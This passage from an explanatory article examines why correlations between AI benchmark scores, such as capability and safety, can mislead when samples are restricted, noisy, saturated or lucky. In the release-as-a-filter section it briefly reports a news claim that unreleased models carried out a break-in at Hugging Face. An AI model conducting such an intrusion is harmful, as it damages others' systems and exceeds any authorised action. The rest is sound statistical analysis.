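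Selection is also unlikely to be the only reason the tests predicted completion poorly. A follow-up, *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), cites research across the sciences in which GRE scores predicted graduate grades better than completion. Those students had also been selected by admissions, so the difference is probably due partly to what finishing a doctorate requires.

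### Release as a filter

AI developers choose which models to release, and outside researchers can usually test only those. If capability and safety both influence the choice, release is a collider. How this selection affects the correlation between them depends on the developer's rule for choosing. The rules below are hypotheses about how a developer might decide.

A developer might release a model if its combined capability and safety are high enough, so a very capable model could be released with weaker safety. It might instead set a separate minimum for each trait, or a safety minimum that rises with capability. The table shows the correlation between the two traits among released models under each rule, if 10% of all models pass. The separate minimums are equally strict, and the rising minimum goes up by one standard deviation of safety for each standard deviation of capability.

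| Release rule | True *r* = −0.50 | True *r* = 0 | True *r* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum total | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Separate minimums | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Safety minimum rises with capability | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Only the first rule creates a false trade-off. Separate minimums weaken the correlation but keep its sign, because a high score on one trait cannot make up for a low score on the other. The rising minimum selects on the difference between safety and capability, so, unlike the first rule, it makes the correlation more positive. A true correlation of −0.50 would appear as 0.33.

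Developers' publications most closely match the third rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires stronger safeguards. The match is imperfect because safeguards include monitoring and blocking around a model, while a safety benchmark may test only the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal use and external release. The company can therefore use a model internally while outside researchers have no access to it.

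Some of the models missing from public samples are very capable. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. According to the article, an Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, which would amount to something like the first rule, but their fear is not evidence that either company follows it. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold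 models back even at a cost.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit the pace of frontier development. A limit that delayed every new frontier model would select on capability alone. It would narrow the range at the top but would not by itself reverse a correlation. Holding back only the strong models that fail a safety test would remove the clearest cases of a trade-off, making the correlation between capability and safety higher among released models than among all models.

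The scores of withheld models are therefore missing for reasons related to the scores themselves, so testing more public models cannot replace them. Outsiders also don't know how much weight companies give to safety, cost and competition in each decision. Without those weights or the missing scores, outsiders can't rule out that the first rule produced a negative correlation among public models, or that the third rule hid a real trade-off behind a positive one.

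## Noise, ceilings and other causes of a weak correlation

A weak correlation among public models may have a cause other than restriction of range. The tests could be noisy or too easy, researchers could have picked models whose scores were partly due to luck, the models could really be alike, or the relationship could change at high capability. Testing a wider range of models is a good remedy for restriction of range, but when the cause is one of these others, it may raise the correlation without solving the problem, or not raise it at all.

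### Measurement error

A model would get a slightly different score on a benchmark if it answered the questions again, or if the benchmark had other questions of the same kind. The average over all such repeats is the model's true score, and the rest of any single score is measurement error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, worked out how much random error weakens a correlation:

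observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Two benchmarks with a true correlation of 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.90 each will have an observed correlation of 0.72, assuming that their errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores.

Error matters more in a narrow group. Let the scores have a variance of 1 in the target population, so that error contributes 1 − reliability. If researchers select models without regard to their errors, this contribution stays the same while the total variance falls to u². The reliability in the sample is then

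restricted reliability = 1 − (1 − reliability)/u²

Here *u* is the spread ratio of the scores themselves, errors included. A reliability of 0.90 falls to 0.60 when *u* is 0.5.

| Reliability in the target population | *u* = 0.8 | *u* = 0.6 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.20 | – |

The last cell is empty because, with a reliability of 0.80, errors alone would give the scores a spread ratio of 0.45.

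Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates for a medical exam to demonstrate the effect in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*. When all the candidates took the exam twice, their two marks correlated at 0.897. The 1,565 who had passed the first time then took the same exam once more, and their second and third marks correlated at only 0.704. The standard deviation of the marks had fallen from about 10 points to 5.85, and with that drop the formula above gives a correlation of 0.71. Tighe and colleagues instead used the direct formula for restriction of range and got 0.77. But the simulation selected candidates on their first mark, which is neither of the two being correlated, so the indirect formula is the right one, and it gives 0.72.

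The standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the errors, barely changed, from 3.07 points for all the candidates to 3.18 for those who had passed. This makes it a better guide than reliability to the quality of a test that only a selected group takes. The second part of the British physicians' membership exam is such a test, because only those who have passed the first part can take it. Its organisers lengthened it from about 150 questions to more than 250, partly because its reliability kept falling short of the 0.8 that the regulator wanted. After that, its reliability averaged 0.83, still well below the first part's 0.91, but its standard error was 2.77 points, smaller than the first part's 3.25.

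Noise and a narrow range usually weaken a correlation together, and researchers can separate their effects by reducing the noise. The two benchmarks in the earlier example have a true correlation of 0.80. If a study picks models by their true capability until the spread of scores on X is half the population's, the observed correlation falls to 0.33. Adding questions or averaging repeated runs would raise it towards 0.48, the correlation that perfectly accurate tests would give in this group. Raising it to 0.80 would require a wider range of models.

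A researcher can get the same 0.48 without further testing by using Spearman's formula, which divides 0.33 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities within the group (0.60 and 0.81). The reliabilities and the correlation have to come from the same group. Dividing the population's correlation of 0.72 by that square root gives 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. Personnel psychologists can make a similar mistake. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations in which Sackett and colleagues found that using reliabilities from a selected group could lead to substantial overestimates of how well a test predicts job performance.

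Unlike noise in Y, noise in X also flattens the slope of Y on X. In the example, this slope falls from 0.72 to 0.48, although the slope between the true scores stays at 0.80. Selecting on the observed X would have kept the slope of Y on X at 0.72.

### Ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when models differ in ability but a test is too easy for the difference to appear in their scores. Suppose all the questions are equally hard and the chance of a correct answer follows the S-shaped curve of item response theory. A small gain in ability then adds about 25 times as much to a score of 50% as to a score of 99%. Random error is also smaller at 99%, but only by a factor of about five. The test therefore measures ability about five times less precisely at 99%, and would need about 25 times as many questions to match its precision at 50%.

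The scores then have a narrow range, though the underlying ability may not. Treating that narrow range as a sign of selection and using the ratio of spreads to correct the correlation would mean guessing at differences the test did not record.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this problem is. They reviewed 61 reports by major AI developers, kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error and converted the result into a saturation index from 0 to 1. An index of at least 0.7, which they called high, requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine benchmarks reached 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

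Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Those curated by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older, so this finding is more tentative. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no apparent difference, and neither did keeping the test questions private, though only eight benchmarks did that. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Age had only a modest effect. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together.

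The figure of 29 depends on the study's method of calculating standard errors, which treats each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. This is meant to stop test size from dominating the index, but it means that a test of 500 questions counts as one of about 22. If the best model on that test scored 80% and the fifth 73%, the index would be 0.74 and the benchmark would count as highly saturated. By the ordinary formula, the gap is 2.6 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as a real difference. The advantage of large test sets also follows partly from how the index is defined, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap. More questions do help separate close models, but the study is weaker evidence for that than it appears.

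The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models tied at 40% would count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call such a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated, but say the two conditions are often hard to tell apart in practice. The clearest check is to give the same models harder questions that test the same skill. If a ceiling was hiding differences between the models, their scores will spread out, and the correlation with other measures of the skill should rise. The scores will stay close together if the models were close in ability all along.

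### Lucky scores

Researchers who study the top of a leaderboard often select models by the same scores they then analyse. Each score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so the top models tend to be both good and lucky with the questions. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

A score is the sum of ability and luck, so selecting models by score pushes the correlation between the two in a negative direction, as described earlier for the sum of two traits. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and a study keeps the top 10% of models, ability and luck correlate at −0.52 among those models. Their scores on a rerun with new questions would correlate at only 0.65 with their original scores and would be lower on average.

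In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top scores on 14 benchmarks from five families. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, they had results for 173 systems on 500 tasks. They drew about 270 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on those tasks, and recorded how much higher the top-ranked system scored on them than on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average difference down, because luck affects scores less on 500 tasks than on 270.

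The correction lowered the score of the two systems tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. The tasks could not determine the order of the 13 leading systems. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This comparison is rough, because luck had probably inflated the previous record as well, but it does show that some of the announced improvements were small.

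Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The largest correction was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, and the smallest was for WildBench, which has 988. Halving the inflation in the top score requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves 200 times. They picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. In simulations where they knew each system's true score, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction can overcorrect when the real gaps between models are about as large as the noise, and it does not correct for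 other causes of inflated scores, such as training on the test questions or publishing only the best results.

The split also helps distinguish lucky scores from a narrow range. If the models scored high by luck, their average falls when they answer new questions, whereas a narrow range alone doesn't change it.

Two of the 14 benchmarks also show that a high top score is a poor sign of a ceiling. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service agents, the best of seven models scored 98.25%, yet Xu and colleagues could sort the seven into six tiers. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the top score was only 86.8%, but 19 of the 81 models shared the leading tier.

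### Models that really are alike

Sometimes models get similar scores because they are similar. Developers train their models on much of the same text and then train them further to be helpful, polite and harmless. For instance, if this makes all models equally agreeable, agreeableness will hardly correlate with anything, even if it is measured well.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models from 49 families a questionnaire measuring the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so the questionnaire was not measuring five separate things. Scores shifted towards socially desirable traits after the training that turns models into assistants.

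With 244 models, the sample was already broad. If the target population is chat assistants and they vary this little, then *u* is close to 1 and the study has no restriction of range to correct. Adding another 200 similar models would make the estimates more precise without widening the spread of scores. Models trained in a very different way might widen it, but they would belong to a different population, and a correlation that depended on them would reveal little about how assistants differ.

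Using people as the standard would also be a mistake. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' answers were generally higher and more concentrated than people's on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Correcting a correlation using the ratio of the models' standard deviation to the human one would describe a population of models as varied as people, and no such population exists.

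Similar questionnaire scores are evidence of similar models only if the questionnaire works on models, which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) give reason to doubt in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Personality questionnaires contain opposite statements about the same trait, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. People who agree more with one kind of statement usually agree less with the other, so their average ratings for the two kinds correlate negatively. If respondents differ mainly in how readily they pick high numbers, whatever the statement, the correlation is positive. When the trait and this response bias are independent, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents, where r is the correlation between the two averages.

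Meyer and colleagues compared 20,993 people with 56 models. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, which implies that bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the ranges were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every statement, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. The bias was weaker in the most capable models but still present.

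In both studies, standard questionnaires detected few real differences in personality between models. This does not establish that the models have the same personality, because a questionnaire that fails to measure a trait would also detect few real differences in it. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the questionnaires are at fault or models lack stable traits of this kind.

Models that score alike on the Big Five may still differ on other traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used questions written specifically for language models and found five traits, including verbosity and guardedness, that could be measured with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.97. None of the five had a statistically significant correlation with the Big Five after correction for the number of comparisons. But when the researchers described situations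 instead of asking about the same traits directly, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions, with an average correlation of −0.07. The high reliabilities therefore show that the models described themselves consistently in one format, but they don't establish that the models behave differently. The evidence that models really are alike is strongest when several kinds of measure agree, each can detect differences that researchers deliberately created, and the scores are well away from the ends of the scale.

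### When the relationship itself changes

A correlation can also be weaker among the most capable models because the underlying relationship is different for them. Weak models might be poor at everything, while strong ones specialise in coding, mathematics or conversation. Benchmark scores would then be less correlated among the strong models, even if the benchmarks were perfectly accurate and those models had a wide range of ability.

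Psychologists have argued about the same possibility in people since 1927, when Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests correlate less among people of high ability, an idea now known as the law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study in which researchers divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning and analysed their scores on seven other tests. The first principal component accounted for 36.2% of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. Dividing the children by spatial or numerical ability gave differences of similar size.

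Other evidence is less clear. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was stronger in the low-ability half at every age, but the difference was significant mainly at age 7, chiefly among girls. A meta-analysis supported the law on average, but only a little more than half of its studies directly confirmed it, according to Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*.

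Splitting a sample at the median restricts the range equally in both halves if the scores follow a bell curve, but real scores are often lopsided. If a test has many easy questions and few hard ones, high scorers bunch together and low scorers spread out. Suppose the two variables correlate at 0.60 overall, and *u* is 0.7 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper. The direct formula then gives a correlation of 0.46 in the lower half and 0.35 in the upper. This looks like diminishing returns, although the relationship is the same throughout.

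Korneev and colleagues tested whether a more advanced method could avoid this problem. The method estimates how strongly each test depends on general ability and on narrower skills, and whether the dependence on the narrower skills weakens as general ability rises. They simulated one dataset with a real effect and two without. Of the two without, one had a stretched scale to imitate a surplus of easy questions, and the other left out everyone above a cut-off in overall ability. The method could not clearly distinguish the three datasets. When they used it to test only for weakening dependence, the apparent effect was about two to three times as large in the sample with the cut-off as in the one with the real effect.

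Low scorers may also have something in common besides low ability. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) reports a simulation in which adding a disturbance, such as illness or low motivation, that affected some people more than others produced apparent diminishing returns. Somebody who is ill does worse on every test, so scores on different tests correlate more strongly among low scorers. A language model that often ignores the required answer format would similarly lose points on many benchmarks.

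Comparing slopes avoids part of the problem, because direct selection on X does not change the slope of a straight line. Researchers can also test for a changing slope without dividing the sample. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes a model that predicts each test score from general ability and its square. A negative coefficient for the square means that each further gain in ability raises the score by less. But a ceiling in Y also flattens the slope at the top, so a flatter slope there is evidence of a real change only if Y still has room to rise.

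The slope can also stay the same while the scatter grows, as it would if equally capable models became more specialised. Researchers can detect this by comparing bands of equal width, such as models that score 70–80 on X and models that score 80–90. Some have done this with automatic measures of summary quality. If X has the same standard deviation in both bands, restriction of range affects the two correlations equally, and any difference between them comes from the slope, the scatter or chance. For example, if the slope is 1, the standard deviation of X is 3 points in each band, and the scatter is 3 points in the lower band and 6 in the upper, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.45. Repeated testing would show how much of the extra scatter is noise.

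Comparing correlations between bands requires many models. For example, a difference between 0.71 and 0.45 becomes statistically significant only with about 50 independent models in each band.

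## Samples made only of the strongest systems

Researchers have often found that two measures agree less when the comparison includes only good systems. The measures may work badly for good systems, or agreement might have dropped for any group of similar systems. Researchers disputed which explanation was right for automatic summaries in 2019 and 2020, and the question has since come up again with language models.

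Most of the figures below are values of Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of systems that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.60 means the order matches for 80% of pairs. Values of τ are usually lower than Pearson's *r* for the same data. If both measures follow bell curves, for example, a τ of 0.50 corresponds to an *r* of 0.71.

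### A dispute over summaries

Developers of summarisation programs rely on automatic metrics, which compare a program's summary with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words shared by the two summaries, and ROUGE-L measures their longest shared sequence of words. Researchers had checked such metrics against human ratings of summaries from competitions in 2008 and 2009, but newer programs wrote better summaries. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) therefore tested whether five metrics that agreed on the competition summaries also agreed on better ones.

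Peyrard used an algorithm that evolved summaries to score as high as possible on one metric at a time. It produced 160,523 summaries, or about 1,763 per topic. The top group contained the summaries that beat LexRank, a standard summarization program, on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. The average τ across the ten pairs of metrics was 0.75 for all the generated summaries, 0.63 for the competition summaries and −0.06 for the top group, where six of the ten pairs had negative correlations.

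Peyrard considered restriction of range as an explanation for the metrics' disagreement on the top group and rejected it. The metrics agreed well on the competition summaries, even though those covered only 35% of the full range of scores, compared with 38% for the top group.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, replied that the width of the range was the cause. They took summaries from Peyrard's collection, generated others for nearly 11,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and scored them all with six metrics. They divided each document's range of scores into three bands of equal width. The table shows τ averaged over the 15 pairs of metrics.

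| Summaries compared | Peyrard's collection | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Bottom third of the range | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Middle third | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Top third | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Agreement fell sharply in every band, and on Peyrard's own collection it was highest in the top band. If the metrics worked poorly mainly on good summaries, agreement should have fallen only a little in the bottom band. The band averages are probably somewhat too high, because Bhandari and colleagues left out correlations that were not statistically significant.

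Peyrard also reported that, among the alternatives that beat a summary on at least one metric, the share that beat it on all five falls as the summary improves. Bhandari and colleagues pointed out that this share tends to fall anyway. Fewer alternatives can beat a better summary on every metric, but a single metric that disagrees with the others can keep up the number that beat it on at least one.

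The reply does not fully explain Peyrard's figures. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had a τ of −0.19 in Peyrard's top group, but Bhandari and colleagues found 0.49 in the top third of the same collection. The two groups covered similar shares of the range, but the selection rules differed. Under Peyrard's rule, a summary could qualify by being excellent on one metric and mediocre on the rest, which lowers correlations in the same way as selecting on a sum. If two metrics follow a bivariate normal distribution with an *r* of 0.92 (a τ of 0.75), keeping the top 5.8% (Peyrard's share) by one metric lowers *r* to 0.66. Keeping the same share by whichever score is higher lowers it to 0.47. The algorithm probably lowered the correlations further, since it produced separate batches of summaries that each excelled on a different metric.

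This may also explain why the competition summaries showed strong agreement over a range of 35%, since nobody had selected them by their scores on these metrics. Bhandari and colleagues defined their bands by the average of the six metrics they were correlating, which is again selection on a sum. Their results are good evidence that the metrics fail below the top as well, but they can't separate the effect of a narrow range from the effect of the rule that narrowed it.

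Peyrard's practical conclusion still holds despite the reply. Developers who want to improve good summaries need to know which metric to trust when the metrics disagree, and only new human ratings of such summaries can show which one.

### Close pairs and outliers

Two years later, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examined how well metrics correlate with human ratings instead of with one another. Researchers usually calculate this correlation over systems that differ greatly in quality, but then use the metric to decide whether a new system is slightly better than the last. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. They therefore calculated τ using only pairs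 of systems with similar automatic scores.

ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings (τ) was 0.45 across all pairs of the 16 systems in the SummEval dataset, but only 0.08 among pairs less than 0.5 points apart. In a second dataset, with 25 systems, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.0. The correlation for BERTScore, a metric that uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest 20% of pairs in SummEval.

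These drops are not evidence that the metrics get worse when systems are close. In SummEval, the closest 20% of pairs were also those less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart. If both scores follow bell curves and the relation between them is the same everywhere, an overall τ of 0.45 implies a τ of about 0.09 for those pairs, almost exactly what Deutsch and colleagues found. BERTScore did better than the 0.26 that the same calculation gives for it. With 16 systems, however, the closest 20% is only 24 pairs, and the human ranking was unstable. Two human rankings based on different samples of about 100 documents agreed at a τ of no more than 0.85. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledged that it would be difficult to draw definite conclusions from so little data. A developer who relies on a gain of half a point still has reason to worry, because an overall correlation of 0.45 does not imply that such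 small gains are meaningful.

The same problem arose in research on machine translation. At an annual translation competition in 2019, the organisers correlated automatic metrics with human ratings, first for all systems and then for smaller and smaller groups of the best. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank, and it was near zero or negative for the best four systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, noted that narrowing the group reduces both the number of systems and their spread. They instead moved a window of four or eight systems through the ranking from worst to best, to keep the number constant.

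They found no consistent trend in the correlation as system quality rose. For translation from German to English, the metric BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, and of −1 for the top four. Changing one of the four systems was enough to reverse the correlation, so a correlation over four systems means little. For English to Kazakh, the correlation fell as the systems got better, even though the best ones were still far from human quality. For English to Chinese, where the best systems were close to human quality, it rose.

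A few very bad systems can have the opposite effect, called range enhancement. Mathur and colleagues identified outlier systems by how far their human ratings were from the median, then recalculated Pearson's *r* without them.

| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
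| English to Finnish | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati to English | YiSi-2 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English to German, two of the 22 systems were outliers. YiSi-2, which scores a translation against the original text without a human translation, gave both low scores, but its scores for the other 20 were unrelated to the human ratings. The last row shows why researchers shouldn't remove outliers automatically. In that row, the metric gave a poor system a high score, and removing the system hid this serious error. Mathur and colleagues advised against reporting only the correlation without outliers in such cases.

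### Rankings of language models

The same question arose for language models when developers began to validate new benchmarks by checking how well they agreed with established ones. Perlitz and colleagues studied this practice using results from over 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, collected up to January 2024, and released their data and method as a software package, BenchBench. Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, also concludes that overlooked choices of method can significantly influence the results.

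Perlitz and colleagues compared the top fifteen, ten and five models on Chatbot Arena using three other tests, including MMLU. This comparison has the weakness that Mathur and colleagues had noted, which is that a smaller group at the top has fewer models as well as more similar ones. Perlitz and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison that kept the number of models equal. They drew some groups at random from all the models that two benchmarks shared, and others from neighbouring models anywhere in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. The benchmarks agreed less on the groups of neighbours, and the gap grew as the groups became smaller. Restriction of range predicts this, since five neighbours cover a much smaller part of the ranking than twenty do.

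The number of models had a separate effect. With only a few randomly chosen models, the standard deviation of τ across groups approached 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared. A developer who tests a new benchmark on six models could report strong or mediocre agreement by chance.

Perlitz and colleagues also divided the models into three tiers. The average τ between benchmarks was just below 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. Agreement was highest in the bottom tier because scores varied much more there. They did not find that the spread of scores explained the difference between the middle and top tiers. But if benchmarks failed specifically for the best models, agreement should have been lowest in the top tier, and it was lowest in the middle.

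*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers and repeated the ranking with different benchmarks and scoring methods. The ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78. The other seven, with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57, and one model, adapted for finance, moved across nine positions. Part of this pattern comes from using ranks, since a model at either end can move in only one direction. The three least stable models had also all been adapted for finance or medicine, so their safety may really vary with the kind of harm tested.

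Studies of frontier models often have very few models to compare. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in conversations in European languages and compared its ranking with those of other benchmarks. For the five models with scores on all of them, Kendall's τ was 0.60 with Chatbot Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp (a test of finding information on the web). Five models form only ten pairs, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.00 comes from three pairs. Two random rankings of five models would reach a τ of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. The paper therefore treats the figures as descriptive.

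Benchmark scores can correlate strongly even among frontier models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified for 34 models from ten developers, and found an *r* of 0.72. For each developer with at least four models in the sample, the correlation among its own models was above 0.87. The models released from 2025 onward scored from 42 to 81 on SWE-bench, so these frontier models still varied widely in ability.

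The paper says that the relationship was undetectable among earlier models because their scores were too compressed. This is doubtful, because the five earlier models' scores ran from 16.8 to 49.0, a span of 32 points, compared with 39 points for the 29 later models. Five scores that span 32 points will usually have a larger standard deviation than 29 scores that span 39. The relationship was more likely undetectable because there were only five earlier models. Another check kept only models scoring at least 40 on SWE-bench, which lowered the correlation to 0.69, but it removed just two models and so hardly narrowed the range.

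### Release date and model size

A wide sample raises the opposite concern, that benchmark scores correlate mainly because some models are newer or larger than others. This concern applies to Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73, because some of its benchmarks include models from many years, and newer models have generally had more training compute. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, includes only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI warns that it might therefore rank some models differently from other benchmarks.

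Epoch AI also compared correlations between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, with correlations between benchmarks of different kinds. The summary on its page gives median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, but the description of the analysis reverses the two figures. The summary is almost certainly right, because it also describes correlations between categories as "nearly as high" as those within them, which would make no sense if they were higher.

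The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 could mean that one general ability underlies most benchmarks, but release dates could also explain much of the correlation between benchmarks. Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.82 with release date would correlate at 0.67 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five shared models. To find out how much agreement remains, researchers need to compare models of the same age or size, or control for these traits statistically.

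Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how correlations between tasks change after controlling for model size. The study used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and questions about dates. Across all the models, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers). The curve accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

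Removing the effect of size is like choosing models that are all equally large, which corresponds to a spread ratio of zero for size in the formula for indirect selection. If size accounts for 31% of the variance in scores on every task, the formula predicts this drop from 0.64 to 0.48, and 31% is well within the range that Kearns found. Scores on different tasks should therefore correlate noticeably less among models of a single size than on a leaderboard of all sizes.

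Kearns argues that the general ability found in earlier studies of benchmark scores is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but the remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that size may not be the whole explanation. After the adjustment, the first principal component still accounted for about 49% of the variance between models, compared with 62% before. Models of equal size can differ in the quality and amount of their training data, and a better-trained model may do better on every task. But some of the remaining agreement may have less interesting causes. All the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so a model that handled the format badly would lose points on all of them. The thousands of models on the leaderboard also shared only 64 architectures, so many were closely related.

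The leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025, and it never included the closed models that lead today. Developers of those models rarely publish their sizes, so researchers can't simply repeat the adjustment for the current frontier.

### Accuracy on shifted data

Studying only the best image classifiers may have hidden a negative relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy, rather than just weakening a positive one. Ordinary accuracy is measured on new images from the same source as the training images, and shifted accuracy is measured on images from elsewhere, such as another hospital or a different set of cameras. If the two rise together, developers can improve ordinary accuracy and expect better results elsewhere too.

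There is strong evidence that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data often have higher accuracy on shifted data, which differ in some way from the data they were trained on. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data, stretching both scales near 0% and 100%, and found that the models lay close to a straight line for many kinds of shift. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newer collection made in the same way. For models tested on satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

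Miller and colleagues included models trained briefly or on as little as 1% of the data, so their range of accuracy was very wide. For the CIFAR-10 models, the correlation would remain strong over a much narrower range. With only a tenth of the original spread, the direct formula predicts a correlation of 0.88, because the scatter around the line is so small. The same narrowing would reduce the correlation to 0.11 for models trained from scratch on photographs of wild animals, where the line accounted for only 53.6% of the variance.

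Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, in which models that detect tumours in tissue images are tested on images from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

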